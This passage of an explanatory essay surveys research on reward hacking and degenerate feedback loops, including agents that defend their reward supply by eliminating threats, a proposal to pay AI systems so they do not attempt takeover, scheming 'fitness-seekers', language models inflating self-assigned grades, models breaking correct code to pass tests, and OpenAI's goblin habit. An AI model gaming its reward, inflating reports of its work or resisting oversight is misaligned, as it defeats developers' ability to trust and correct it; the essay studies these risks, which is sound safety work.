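Whether an agent defends its reward depends partly on how the reward is limited. If there is no upper limit, an agent that has secured its reward still has a reason to expand, because a larger memory can hold a larger number. If the limit is 1 per step, the agent has no use for a larger number but still wants more steps. Only a limit on the total removes the motive to keep receiving reward. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker can score just once, so it has nothing to protect after it falsely registers success. Until then, it may need a safe place to use the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could get by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

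The agent's horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks, matters just as much. Suppose a secured agent receives 1 point a day, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone cuts off its supply for good. It could remove this risk completely, but the effort would cost it the first five days' reward. The two options are worth the following:

| How far the agent looks ahead | Expected reward if idle | Expected reward if it defends |
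|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9.6 | 5 |
| 33 days | 28.2 | 28 |
| 34 days | 28.9 | 29 |
| 100 days | 63.4 | 95 |

An agent defends itself only if it considers more than 34 days of future reward; otherwise it stays idle. Lowering the daily risk to 0.01% raises this threshold to 319 days, but an agent that looks far enough ahead will still defend itself.

The example favours idleness because the agent has to give up reward to defend itself. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker can defend itself while the box gives it full reward, so it loses nothing by doing so, and any remaining risk is worth reducing. Cohen makes the same point with an agent that will act to raise its chance of a million years of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. People eventually stop because effort tires them or they have other things to do, and Cohen doesn't see how to build a similar reason to stop into an agent. A short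 horizon is easier to build. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave this way, because even a small experiment would use up too much of the time it cares about.

A limit on total reward might seem to solve the problem, but a recent experiment shows that it does not guarantee useful work. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world called DoorKey, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent also had three "needs", for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. The needs grew over time, and the agent earned reward for relieving them. If D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, the reward at each step is

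D(before) − D(after).

These differences cancel when added up, so the total over an attempt is D at the start minus D at the end. Every need started at 0.5, so D started at 0.75, and no agent could collect more than that from its needs. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all their needs to zero.

Agents with the extra action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second grid world, agents with the action succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, and agents without it succeeded in all 20. The needs were meant to help the agents learn. But under one set of training conditions, agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs solved it in only 1 of 20.

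These agents scored lower than they could have. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 more point, and Metoyer found that on every layout sampled, the agent could get at least 1.46 points by using the reset once or twice and then solving the task. The standard training algorithm did not find this strategy, and most agents with the reset continued to act almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 points per reset was enough to make every run succeed.

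The experiment somewhat supports the idea that easy reward can stop a learner from developing harder skills, which the safety valve requires. But it also shows that a developer can easily get the skills back. The agents had no enemies and no way to defend anything, so the fact that they didn't is no evidence about what a more capable planner would do.

### Giving the agent its reward on purpose

If an AI wants something that takes few resources to provide, its developers could provide it and remove the AI's reason to seize it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends giving AI systems nearly everything of this kind that they want, as long as they aren't caught undermining human control. The most likely preference of this kind is for a high score. Developers can satisfy this preference by computing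 a training update with the maximum reward and never deploying the updated weights.

The proposal compares this preference to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but a hungry person with food available is no threat to anyone. Hunger helps a dog trainer only while the trainer controls the food. A hungry dog has little reason to obey when it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of treats. Redwood Research has in mind AI systems that do safety research too difficult for people to check, and that might find it easier to look successful than to succeed.

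To find out how large a payment is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice on real tasks. It could take a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, with a neutral outcome the rest of the time. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two options. During normal use, they would then give the AI that payment after every task in which it appeared to cooperate.

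An AI that wants only cheap things should then attempt a takeover only if

p > 0.99 × c,

where p is its estimated chance of success and c is its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is 90% confident in them, it needs a success chance above 89%. If it is only 50% confident, a little under 50% will do. The developers' honesty is therefore part of the safety measure, and the proposal wants them to keep their promises even in experiments.

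This changes the earlier comparison between idleness and defence, because the developers protect the supply and the AI can best keep it by behaving. But the comparison still depends on the AI's time horizon. The procedure suits an AI that wants a high score on its present task, which the developers can provide in full that day. An AI that wants high scores for the next million years needs every future developer to keep the promise, and c may then be very low. Redwood Research accepts that its method cannot test an AI's wish to have its weights stored permanently, because developers either store them or don't, and cannot vary the offer from task to task.

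The proposal has other problems, most of which Redwood Research raises itself. An AI may also want things that are hard for the company to grant, such as influence over the models the company uses, or it may want a high score only as a means to long-term power. If nine-tenths of an AI's motivation is for reward and one-tenth is for power, satisfying its desire for reward could leave it acting almost entirely on its desire for power. It would still be more afraid of getting caught than an AI that had only ever wanted power.

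A satisfied AI might also put in less effort, as Metoyer's agents did for a different reason. Developers can measure this before deployment, and Redwood Research thinks a little extra training might correct it. An AI that overestimates its chance of success might attempt a takeover anyway. Once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people, their actual chance of success could be close to 1 and no reward would be enough to deter them, so Redwood Research doesn't present the method as a permanent solution.

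The biggest practical obstacle is finding out what an AI wants. In two trials of the proposed procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered charitable donations as payment. It reluctantly chose a $50 donation with $5 more for doing the task well in one trial, and declined to choose in the other. Both times it generally denied having preferences of this kind. It may have been right, or it may have learned that admitting to them looks bad.

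Developers could avoid some of the guesswork by deciding in advance what the AI will want. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively suggests shaping training so that if an AI learns to hack its rewards, it does so out of a harmless desire for reward that developers can later satisfy. They would have to satisfy it separately from the training that makes the AI useful, because an AI can't learn which behavior is better if everything it does earns full reward.

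## Drift without any wish for reward

Premise 1 of the thought experiment requires only that a score guides the system, not that the system wants reward. The agents in the delusion box wanted reward by definition, but Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption that systems trained on reward come to want it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If Turner is right, such reward-seekers may be rare among trained systems. Degenerate loops could still be common, because selection can produce one from variants that want nothing.

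### What reward does to a learner

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward to finishing the task when it can have only one. Such a research agent would rather receive 100 marks for a report it never wrote than write an excellent report that nobody marks. Turner doubts that training by reward will produce agents motivated mainly by reward.

The argument starts from the premise that training algorithms use reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or the routine for taking out a wallet. Reward does not create thoughts about reward by itself, but if the person had been thinking "eating this will activate my reward circuitry", that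 thought would get stronger too, and over time the person might become a reward optimizer.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something anyone would want, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot later works out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button, it would only become more inclined to press buttons. Training has taught it to put rubbish in bins, and it can predict that it would do less of that if it became a button-presser, so it leaves the button alone. This is the goal-preservation argument, applied to whatever goals training produces.

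Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward.

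Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that the conditions for these proofs do not hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action even once would quickly destroy itself. An AI may therefore never try some highly rewarding actions, just as a person can go through life without trying cocaine.

Turner expects trained agents to have some weaker desire for reward, and accepts that a robot that bumped the button early in training might learn to press it. The original 2022 essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but Turner withdrew this as a general claim that November. A note from 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without learning to predict what each action will do. Turner had not analysed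 what happens when the learner starts as a pretrained language model, as most of today's agents do.

### Does training favour trying to be reinforced?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives the main opposing argument. If an agent aims at anything other than reinforcement, pursuing that aim will sometimes earn it less reward in training, and each update will then push it towards caring more about reinforcement. For a sufficiently capable system that understands its situation, "the best way to get reinforced is to try to get reinforced". The research agent's citation check creates this conflict, because an agent that wants true claims will keep the check and earn fewer marks.

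Kokotajlo also lists reasons for doubt. Such conflicts might never arise in training, or might be so rare that training ends before they have much effect. Something else might track reward perfectly and be easier to learn, like moving up and to the right in some video games. Most people are not obsessed with their own reward systems. Developers could catch a reward-seeker by heavily rewarding something that its written instructions clearly forbid. When a system meets situations unlike its training, past rewards do not determine which of several equally successful goals it will follow.

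The forecast is about a hypothetical future system that automates AI research. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that pursuing reinforcement would be prominent among its goals, and two colleagues gave 20% and 5%. All three had the same arguments, so the arguments evidently do little to determine the answer.

Another reply is that Turner considered too narrow a class of algorithms. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for many kinds of algorithm. The clearest case is an algorithm that learns to predict reward and compares plans by their predicted reward. Turner accepts the point for AIXI, which explicitly maximises reward, but does not think AIXI resembles real trained systems.

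Language models fall in between. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, but the models can also write out plans and predict how a grader will respond. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, so the thought "this would get a high mark" can occur from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen it. This weakens the pizza argument, which relies on such thoughts being mostly absent. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment suggesting that a model is more likely to seek reward if it has been trained on documents that describe models as reward hackers.

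Ordinary reward hacking is poor evidence of whether an agent wants reward. A coding agent that writes the expected answers into its program may want to pass the tests, or may only be repeating a habit that passed them before. A better test, based on Turner's definition, is to make the agent choose between the reward and the task.

### Reward-seeking as one kind of fitness-seeking

In December 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* widened the discussion from reward-seekers to "fitness-seekers". It sets them beside two other kinds of system that training could favour just as strongly, schemers and "kludges" of narrower motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) defines *fitness-seeking* as a family of misaligned motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes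 several members of the family. The research agent could be any of these:

| Kind of system | What it seeks | How the research agent might behave |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward for the current attempt at a task | Does whatever raises the mark for this report |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The reward that follows its current action | Chooses each step for its own payoff, even if earlier steps lose by it |
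| Deployment-influence seeker | To be the system that shapes behaviour in use | Gives up marks if a suspiciously high one might get it replaced |
| Schemer | Something that influence would help it get, such as long-term power | Earns good marks while they serve that purpose |
| Kludge | Several narrower things, depending on the situation | Cites heavily and sounds confident, with no thought of marks |

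When a single reward arrives at the end of a task, the first two kinds behave identically. These kinds are hypotheses about what training might produce, so *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, asks whether a given starting model and training process will produce a reward-seeker. The kludge matters most here because it can score as well as a reward-seeker without seeking reward.

### How much of a gain is real

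Selection can work on things much simpler than a kludge. Suppose a process makes many variants of a program, scores them and keeps the best. The variants know nothing about the score. Let Q be a variant's true quality and E the evaluator's error, so that its score is

S = Q + E.

Suppose that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages, so that an average variant has Q = 0 and E = 0. If a variant scores s, how good is it likely to be? Try the estimate k·s, and choose k so that the remainder, Q − kS, has no correlation with the score. Since E is independent of Q, the covariance of Q and S is just Var(Q), so

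Var(Q) − k·[Var(Q) + Var(E)] = 0,

which gives

k = Var(Q) / [Var(Q) + Var(E)].

Because these quantities are normally distributed, a remainder uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so it averages zero at every score. Variants that score s therefore have an average quality of exactly k·s. On average, a fraction k of a winner's lead is real and the rest is error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula for language models trained against an imperfect judge. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) connects it to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. The share of each gain in score that reflects quality is also the square of the correlation between score and quality, as follows from the definitions in *On Goodhart's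 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Even when a score correlates 0.9 with quality, 19% of each gain is error.

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of 2, the share is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. As the easy improvements run out and the variants become more alike, the standard deviation of quality might shrink to 0.5. That would not in itself reduce the evaluator's errors, and if their standard deviation stays at 2, the share falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 4), or about 6%.

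This change barely shows in the score. The best of ten variants scores on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a lead of 3.44 points before the spread shrinks and 3.17 afterwards. The real part of that lead falls from 0.69 points to 0.19.

### From one selection to a drift

How the agent changes over many rounds depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Suppose the judge gives a report 75 one day and would have given it 70 the next. That error affects only one marking, and later versions of the agent can't inherit it. But if the judge always overrates confident prose, a variant that writes confidently will get the same bonus every time, and so will its descendants.

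Suppose all the error is of this lasting kind. In each round, the process makes ten variants of the current version and keeps the one with the highest score. The changes have a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for unearned appeal to the judge. After ten rounds, the score has risen by 34.4 points, of which 6.9 are quality and 27.5 are appeal. If the standard deviation for quality then falls to 0.5, ten more rounds add 31.7 points to the score but only 1.9 to quality. Most of the gain comes from the judge's mistakes because the variants differ more in appeal than in quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) distinguishes between using a biased evaluator once, which gives a wrong number, and using it in a loop, which moves the system in the wrong direction.

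Quality still rises slowly in this example, but it starts to fall if the typical change is harmful, as random edits to a good program tend to be. Suppose the average change lowers quality by 0.5 points. The winner of each round then improves quality by 0.19 points at first (0.69 − 0.5), but lowers it by 0.31 once the spread has shrunk. The score still rises by about 2.7 points a round, so the loop has become degenerate.

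Chance errors in scoring can also cause a decline. A loop that keeps whatever scores better will sometimes accept a harmful change by luck, even if it uses fresh test questions each time. Every accepted change shows a measured gain while true performance drifts downwards. Hu and Tang prove this for the extreme case in which every proposed change is equally harmful, so selection has no better changes to choose. This case is plausible, since most of the changes that language models proposed to their own instructions in their experiments were harmful after the first round.

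### What fresh measurement changes

An outside evaluator with independent errors would correct the record of progress, because on average it would confirm only the real part of a winner's lead, or 0.69 of the 3.44 points in the example. When Hu and Tang retested the first and latest versions of their systems on 64 questions that had not been used for selection, the average exaggeration disappeared. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains they were supposed to measure.

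If k is known, multiplying every lead by k also corrects the record without new data, but the variants stay in the same order, so the same one wins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that such a statistical correction need not lead to a better choice, because it adds no information to the score.

The correction can still show when to keep the old version. If the average change lowers quality by 0.5 points, a variant can be expected to improve quality only if it outscores its parent by more than 2 points when the spread in quality is 1, or by more than 8 when the spread is 0.5. Hardly any variant would clear the second threshold, so the loop would nearly stop. Rules of this type are sensible in theory, but when Hu and Tang tried them in loops that reused the same questions, the final results were no better than those from keeping the highest scorer.

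The new measurement can steer the loop towards quality only if it is used to choose the winner. Averaging the marks of four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance from 4 to 1 and raises the real share from 20% to 50%. Two such judges raise it to 33%, but only to 22% if their errors have a correlation of 0.75. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) treats errors shared between the grader used in development and the grader used in an audit as a problem separate from noise. A second judge from the same model family could well overrate the same confident prose.

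Another option is to replace the judge. The new judge would probably give lower scores to whatever had fooled the old one, so the system's score would drop. Further selection would then favor whatever the new judge overrates. Gao and colleagues calculate that regularly retraining a judge on new human feedback should eventually raise true quality, but without reducing the loss this formula describes. The benefit comes from correcting another kind of error that the formula leaves out.

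### Where the model fails

If the formula were the whole story, true quality would always rise with the score, however hard the selection. Gao and colleagues found that it does not. They used a large reward model, a program that scores text, in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and a small reward model picked its favourite. As n grew, the score from the large model rose at first and later fell. It closely followed

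R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. R peaks at d = α/2β.

Picking the best of n answers does not change the language model, so it cannot give the model a wish for reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the small reward models had seen in training. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, a reward model could learn to favour length even where it no longer helps.

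A wider search can produce a worse result when the normality assumption fails. If the standard deviations are still 1 and 2, but one variant in 1,000 also triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score regardless of its quality, the highest-scoring of 100 variants is about 1.0 point better in quality than the average variant. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is only about 0.6 points better, because it has usually triggered the bug. Without the bug, the highest-scoring of 1,000 would be 1.45 points better. A variant that edited the rubric would have the same effect.

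Independence fails whenever pleasing the judge takes something away from the work, such as the hours that polishing a report takes from checking it. If c is the covariance between quality and error, the real share becomes

[Var(Q) + c] / [Var(Q) + Var(E) + 2c].

This is negative when c is below −Var(Q), and higher scores then indicate worse work. If the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 2 for error, that happens when the correlation between them is below −0.5. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.5, a correlation below −0.25 is enough. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that for normally distributed quantities the problem cannot arise as long as quality varies more than the error does. A loop that has run out of easy improvements is likely to stop meeting that condition.

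A time limit can link score and quality in a similar way without any randomness. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when a benchmark cuts each task off after a fixed time, every accepted update can raise the score while reducing the number of tasks the system could eventually solve. For example, three successive versions might solve 4, 5 and 6 tasks within the limit, but 10, 8 and 6 if allowed to finish. Running the benchmark occasionally with a longer limit would expose the loss. It is an open question how fast the drift could grow if the system adapted to the timing of these checks.

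The evaluator may also change. Its errors can grow in the direction the loop is already moving if the company trains each new judge on the previous judge's scores, but they may shrink if staff read the winning reports and correct the rubric.

In the model, variants also arise blindly, whereas an AI that designs its successors can choose which changes to try. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects evolution among such systems to differ radically from biological evolution, partly because mutations in DNA are random. A designer can use its understanding of the work to propose changes that are better than average in quality, or its understanding of the judge to propose changes that are better than average at pleasing it. A wish for reward would matter here because it would give the system a reason to look for changes that please the judge.

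## Evidence from language models that grade themselves

The most direct way to test the thought experiment is to let a model grade its own work and then train it on the grade. Such a model can raise its reward just by writing a higher number, without fooling a judge or finding a file to edit. Milder versions are already common. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model's criticism of its own answers helps produce its training data.

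### When a model sets its own reward

Africa and Ting first worked out when controlling the measurement pays better than doing the task. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1. In each round, the agent can either work, which earns at most r on average (with r below 1), or manipulate the measurement, which earns 1 on average. Both options are always available. With future rewards discounted by γ per round, as before, manipulating in every round is worth 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. An agent that works this round and does as well as possible afterwards gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

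1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

The agent therefore gives up at least 1 − r in reward when it spends a round working, however far ahead it plans. If its work earns 0.2 on average, it gives up at least 0.8.

The result depends on the agent being able to keep manipulating its grades. Suppose instead that the designers notice the first inflated grade and give no reward from then on. Manipulating is then worth 1 in total, while steady work that earns r each round is worth r/(1 − γ). Work is worth more if γ is above 1 − r, so an agent whose work earns 0.2 each round should stay honest if γ is above 0.8.

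In the experiments, the model wrote an answer and then a grade g between 0 and 1, and nobody checked for inflated grades. In one condition, g was the reward. A model that always writes 1 there is wireheading in the sense used here, because the quality of its answers no longer affects its reward.

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They measured the "accuracy" of summaries by ROUGE score, which is based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the algorithm made the model's output more likely if the reward was above a running average, and less likely if it was below.

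They compared three conditions, and measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | True score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade set its reward on the summaries, the reward soon reached about 0.95, while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the model's grade set its reward, so the extra 0.37 of inflation comes from letting the model control its reward.

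The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but even a good summary usually gets a ROUGE score well below 1, because there are many ways to word it. A model that gives a decent summary 0.7 may just be using a different scale. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was also much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where honest work has a lower expected reward. Easy tasks also leave less room for inflation, which may explain part of the difference. A model that always gives itself a 1 and is right 80% of the time can inflate its grades by only 0.2.

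Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting think capable models might treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. However, correct sums earned no reward in themselves in this condition, so Mistral may have kept an ability that its training did not push it to lose.

This is a clear example of premise 3, because writing a grade of 1 takes no more effort than writing a grade of 0.2. The experiment also shows that a model can learn the shortcut within 500 rounds of ordinary training, at least when the shortcut is a number it writes every time. It does not show how larger models would behave, or how often a model would find a shortcut that took several steps. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when the grades don't determine its reward, for instance to influence whether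 its developers deploy it. Their design couldn't detect that kind of inflation.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model can also be rewarded based on how well its own answers agree. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, write 32 answers to each problem. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The training never used the correct answers.

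Training a model to give its own most common answer can work because that answer is right more often than a single attempt. Suppose four questions each have one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time on three questions and 40% of the time on the fourth. Its average accuracy is 55%. If training makes it give its most common answer every time, it gets three questions right, so accuracy rises to 75%. But if it starts at 40% on three questions and 60% on the fourth, the same training lowers its accuracy from 45% to 25%.

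*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for a single prompt, that under this reward the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

Shafayat and colleagues found that the model's accuracy at first roughly doubled on three competition-mathematics tests it had not trained on. When the training problems came from two of the three collections they used, the best result matched that of training on correct answers. With the third collection, DAPO, which was harder, accuracy rose just as fast to begin with, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed.

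The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This policy maximizes the reward. If 60% of the answers to a problem agree, the average reward is 0.6, but a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns 1 without solving any of them. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

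The model may lose less ability than its answers suggest. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models did about equally well on coding and general-knowledge tests before and after this kind of collapse. The collapsed models' mathematical reasoning was still largely orderly, but they gave the same wrong final answer. Models trained on their own confidence instead came to concentrate almost all their probability on a small set of words.

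Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stopping early.** A set of problems with known answers, only 1% the size of DAPO, was enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them throughout training. This prevented the collapse and worked about as well as updating the answers.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO greatly delayed the collapse. They could choose these problems without knowing the answers, by looking for those on which the model agreed with itself most.

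The second remedy works because the model can no longer change the labels it is graded against. If it starts giving the same answer to every question, it stops matching those labels and loses reward. However, the labels stay as inaccurate as they were at the start.

Collapse is also less of a problem with few questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 questions of a single test, it settled on one answer for each question. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model had almost nothing left to learn, and its accuracy stayed high. With a large collection, the model keeps getting new questions, so training rewards a habit that makes its answers to each question agree.

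Later work suggests that the collapse is not limited to one model or one way of measuring agreement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested rewards based on majority votes and on various measures of a model's confidence. All of these rewards raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, and less on engineering choices. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one of the tested models, one specialized for mathematics, remained stable under prolonged training on majority votes. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

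He and colleagues had better results with rewards that depend on something other than the model's own opinion. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and a model rewarded for passing such checks kept improving without the same collapse. They describe this evidence as preliminary. A model cannot pass such a check merely by agreeing with itself, though the check can still have flaws.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

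If majority votes are often wrong, it is surprising that training on them works as well as it does. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they push the model in the same direction.

Each training step combines the adjustments from many questions into one change to the weights. In the models measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, and other questions accounted for the rest. One wrong label therefore has little effect, even on the model's answers to its own question.

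Suppose 100 questions each contribute one unit of adjustment in a shared, useful direction and one unit of error in a random direction. The useful parts add up to 100 units, but the errors partly cancel and come to about 10. With 10,000 questions, the totals are 10,000 and about 100. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would grow as fast as the useful part, and a larger batch would not help.

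Random mistakes in marking have a similarly mild effect. Let each correct mark m, which is 0 or 1, flip with probability ε. The average mark becomes

(1 − ε)m + ε(1 − m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)m.

The training algorithm compares each answer's mark with the average for its question, so the constant ε cancels out, leaving the original signal multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of marks wrong, the expected step is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

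Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Flipping 30% of the marks at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a single rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. On all five models tested, the errors in majority votes behaved like random errors. In one batch, the most common answer was wrong for 76 questions, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

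Learning on one question can correct a model's answer to another, so training can do more than strengthen the answer the model already favours on each question. This may also explain why the collapse looks so different from the early gains. Once a model starts to favour one answer on every question, its errors all lean towards that answer. Wilson and colleagues do not claim that majority votes are as good as correct answers over a whole run, and in their experiments the model trained on correct answers still performed better at the end.

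Whether errors are random or shared also determines whether selecting for a high score drifts away from selecting for quality. Wilson and colleagues found that learned reward models, which tend to prefer certain kinds of response regardless of the question, gave worse updates than majority votes.

### Loops without any training

A loop can also form while a model is in use, with its weights fixed, because its earlier outputs and the responses to them become part of the text it reads next. Pan, Jones and colleagues named this problem in their 2024 paper *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In their example, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its previous tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. They distinguish *output-refinement*, in which the model keeps revising what it produces, from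 *policy-refinement*, in which it changes how it goes about the task. They argue that tests on a fixed set of prompts miss both, since the harm builds up through feedback.

Their definition concerns harmful side effects, so it also covers an agent that achieves its stated goal. A follow-up, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), was closer to self-grading. One model wrote essays, another scored them and gave advice, and the first revised its work. Human readers scored the essays by the same criteria. Reward hacking meant that the evaluator's scores diverged from the human scores, which could happen without any change to either model's weights.

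*COBALT* (2026) studied how models respond to bad feedback. The models wrote programs and saw test results, some of which were wrong. They couldn't edit the tests, so a model with a correct program had to either keep it despite a failed test or break it to pass. Even the latest models in the study often broke correct programs. Some of this may be misplaced trust, since a failed test is usually good evidence of a bug. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced the problem but did not remove it.

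Engineers can also optimise a model's written instructions without changing its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines what happens when the score that guides this process is flawed. The researchers measured how often a model exploited the score, and how often another model could find the exploit stated in the instructions or in the first model's reasoning.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

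A habit that starts in one model can also pass to its successors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

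The habit did not seem alarming at that point, but it became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI traced it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

The instructions didn't mention goblins, but during training a reward signal scored how well responses fitted the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without creatures, and found that the signal tended to favour those with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Adding the word "goblin" is much easier than being witty about the subject.

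OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy responses, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. The company describes the following loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The model produces that habit more often.
4. Some of its responses become examples for later training, in which a model learns to imitate them.
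5. The model that learns from them becomes still more likely to repeat the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creatures out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of these mentions. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to discourage them. A search found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but it also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

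The comparison of rewarded responses is good evidence for how the loop started. The rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with recycled responses then carrying the habit forward, but OpenAI did not measure how much they contributed compared with the original reward. The models did not become useless, so this was drift rather than a fully degenerate loop.

The case fits the selection formula well, since the reward model consistently favoured mentions of creatures, and successive models could inherit that error. No model needed to want reward or know that the signal existed. People noticed because goblins are conspicuous, but if the reward had favoured a slightly more confident tone, the same loop could have run for much longer before anyone complained.

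### Inputs that researchers made to please a model

The goblins arose by accident, but in 2026 researchers deliberately searched for content that models would like as much as possible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* calls this content "euphorics". The project covered 56 models and studies *functional wellbeing*, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad. It takes no position on whether models are conscious.

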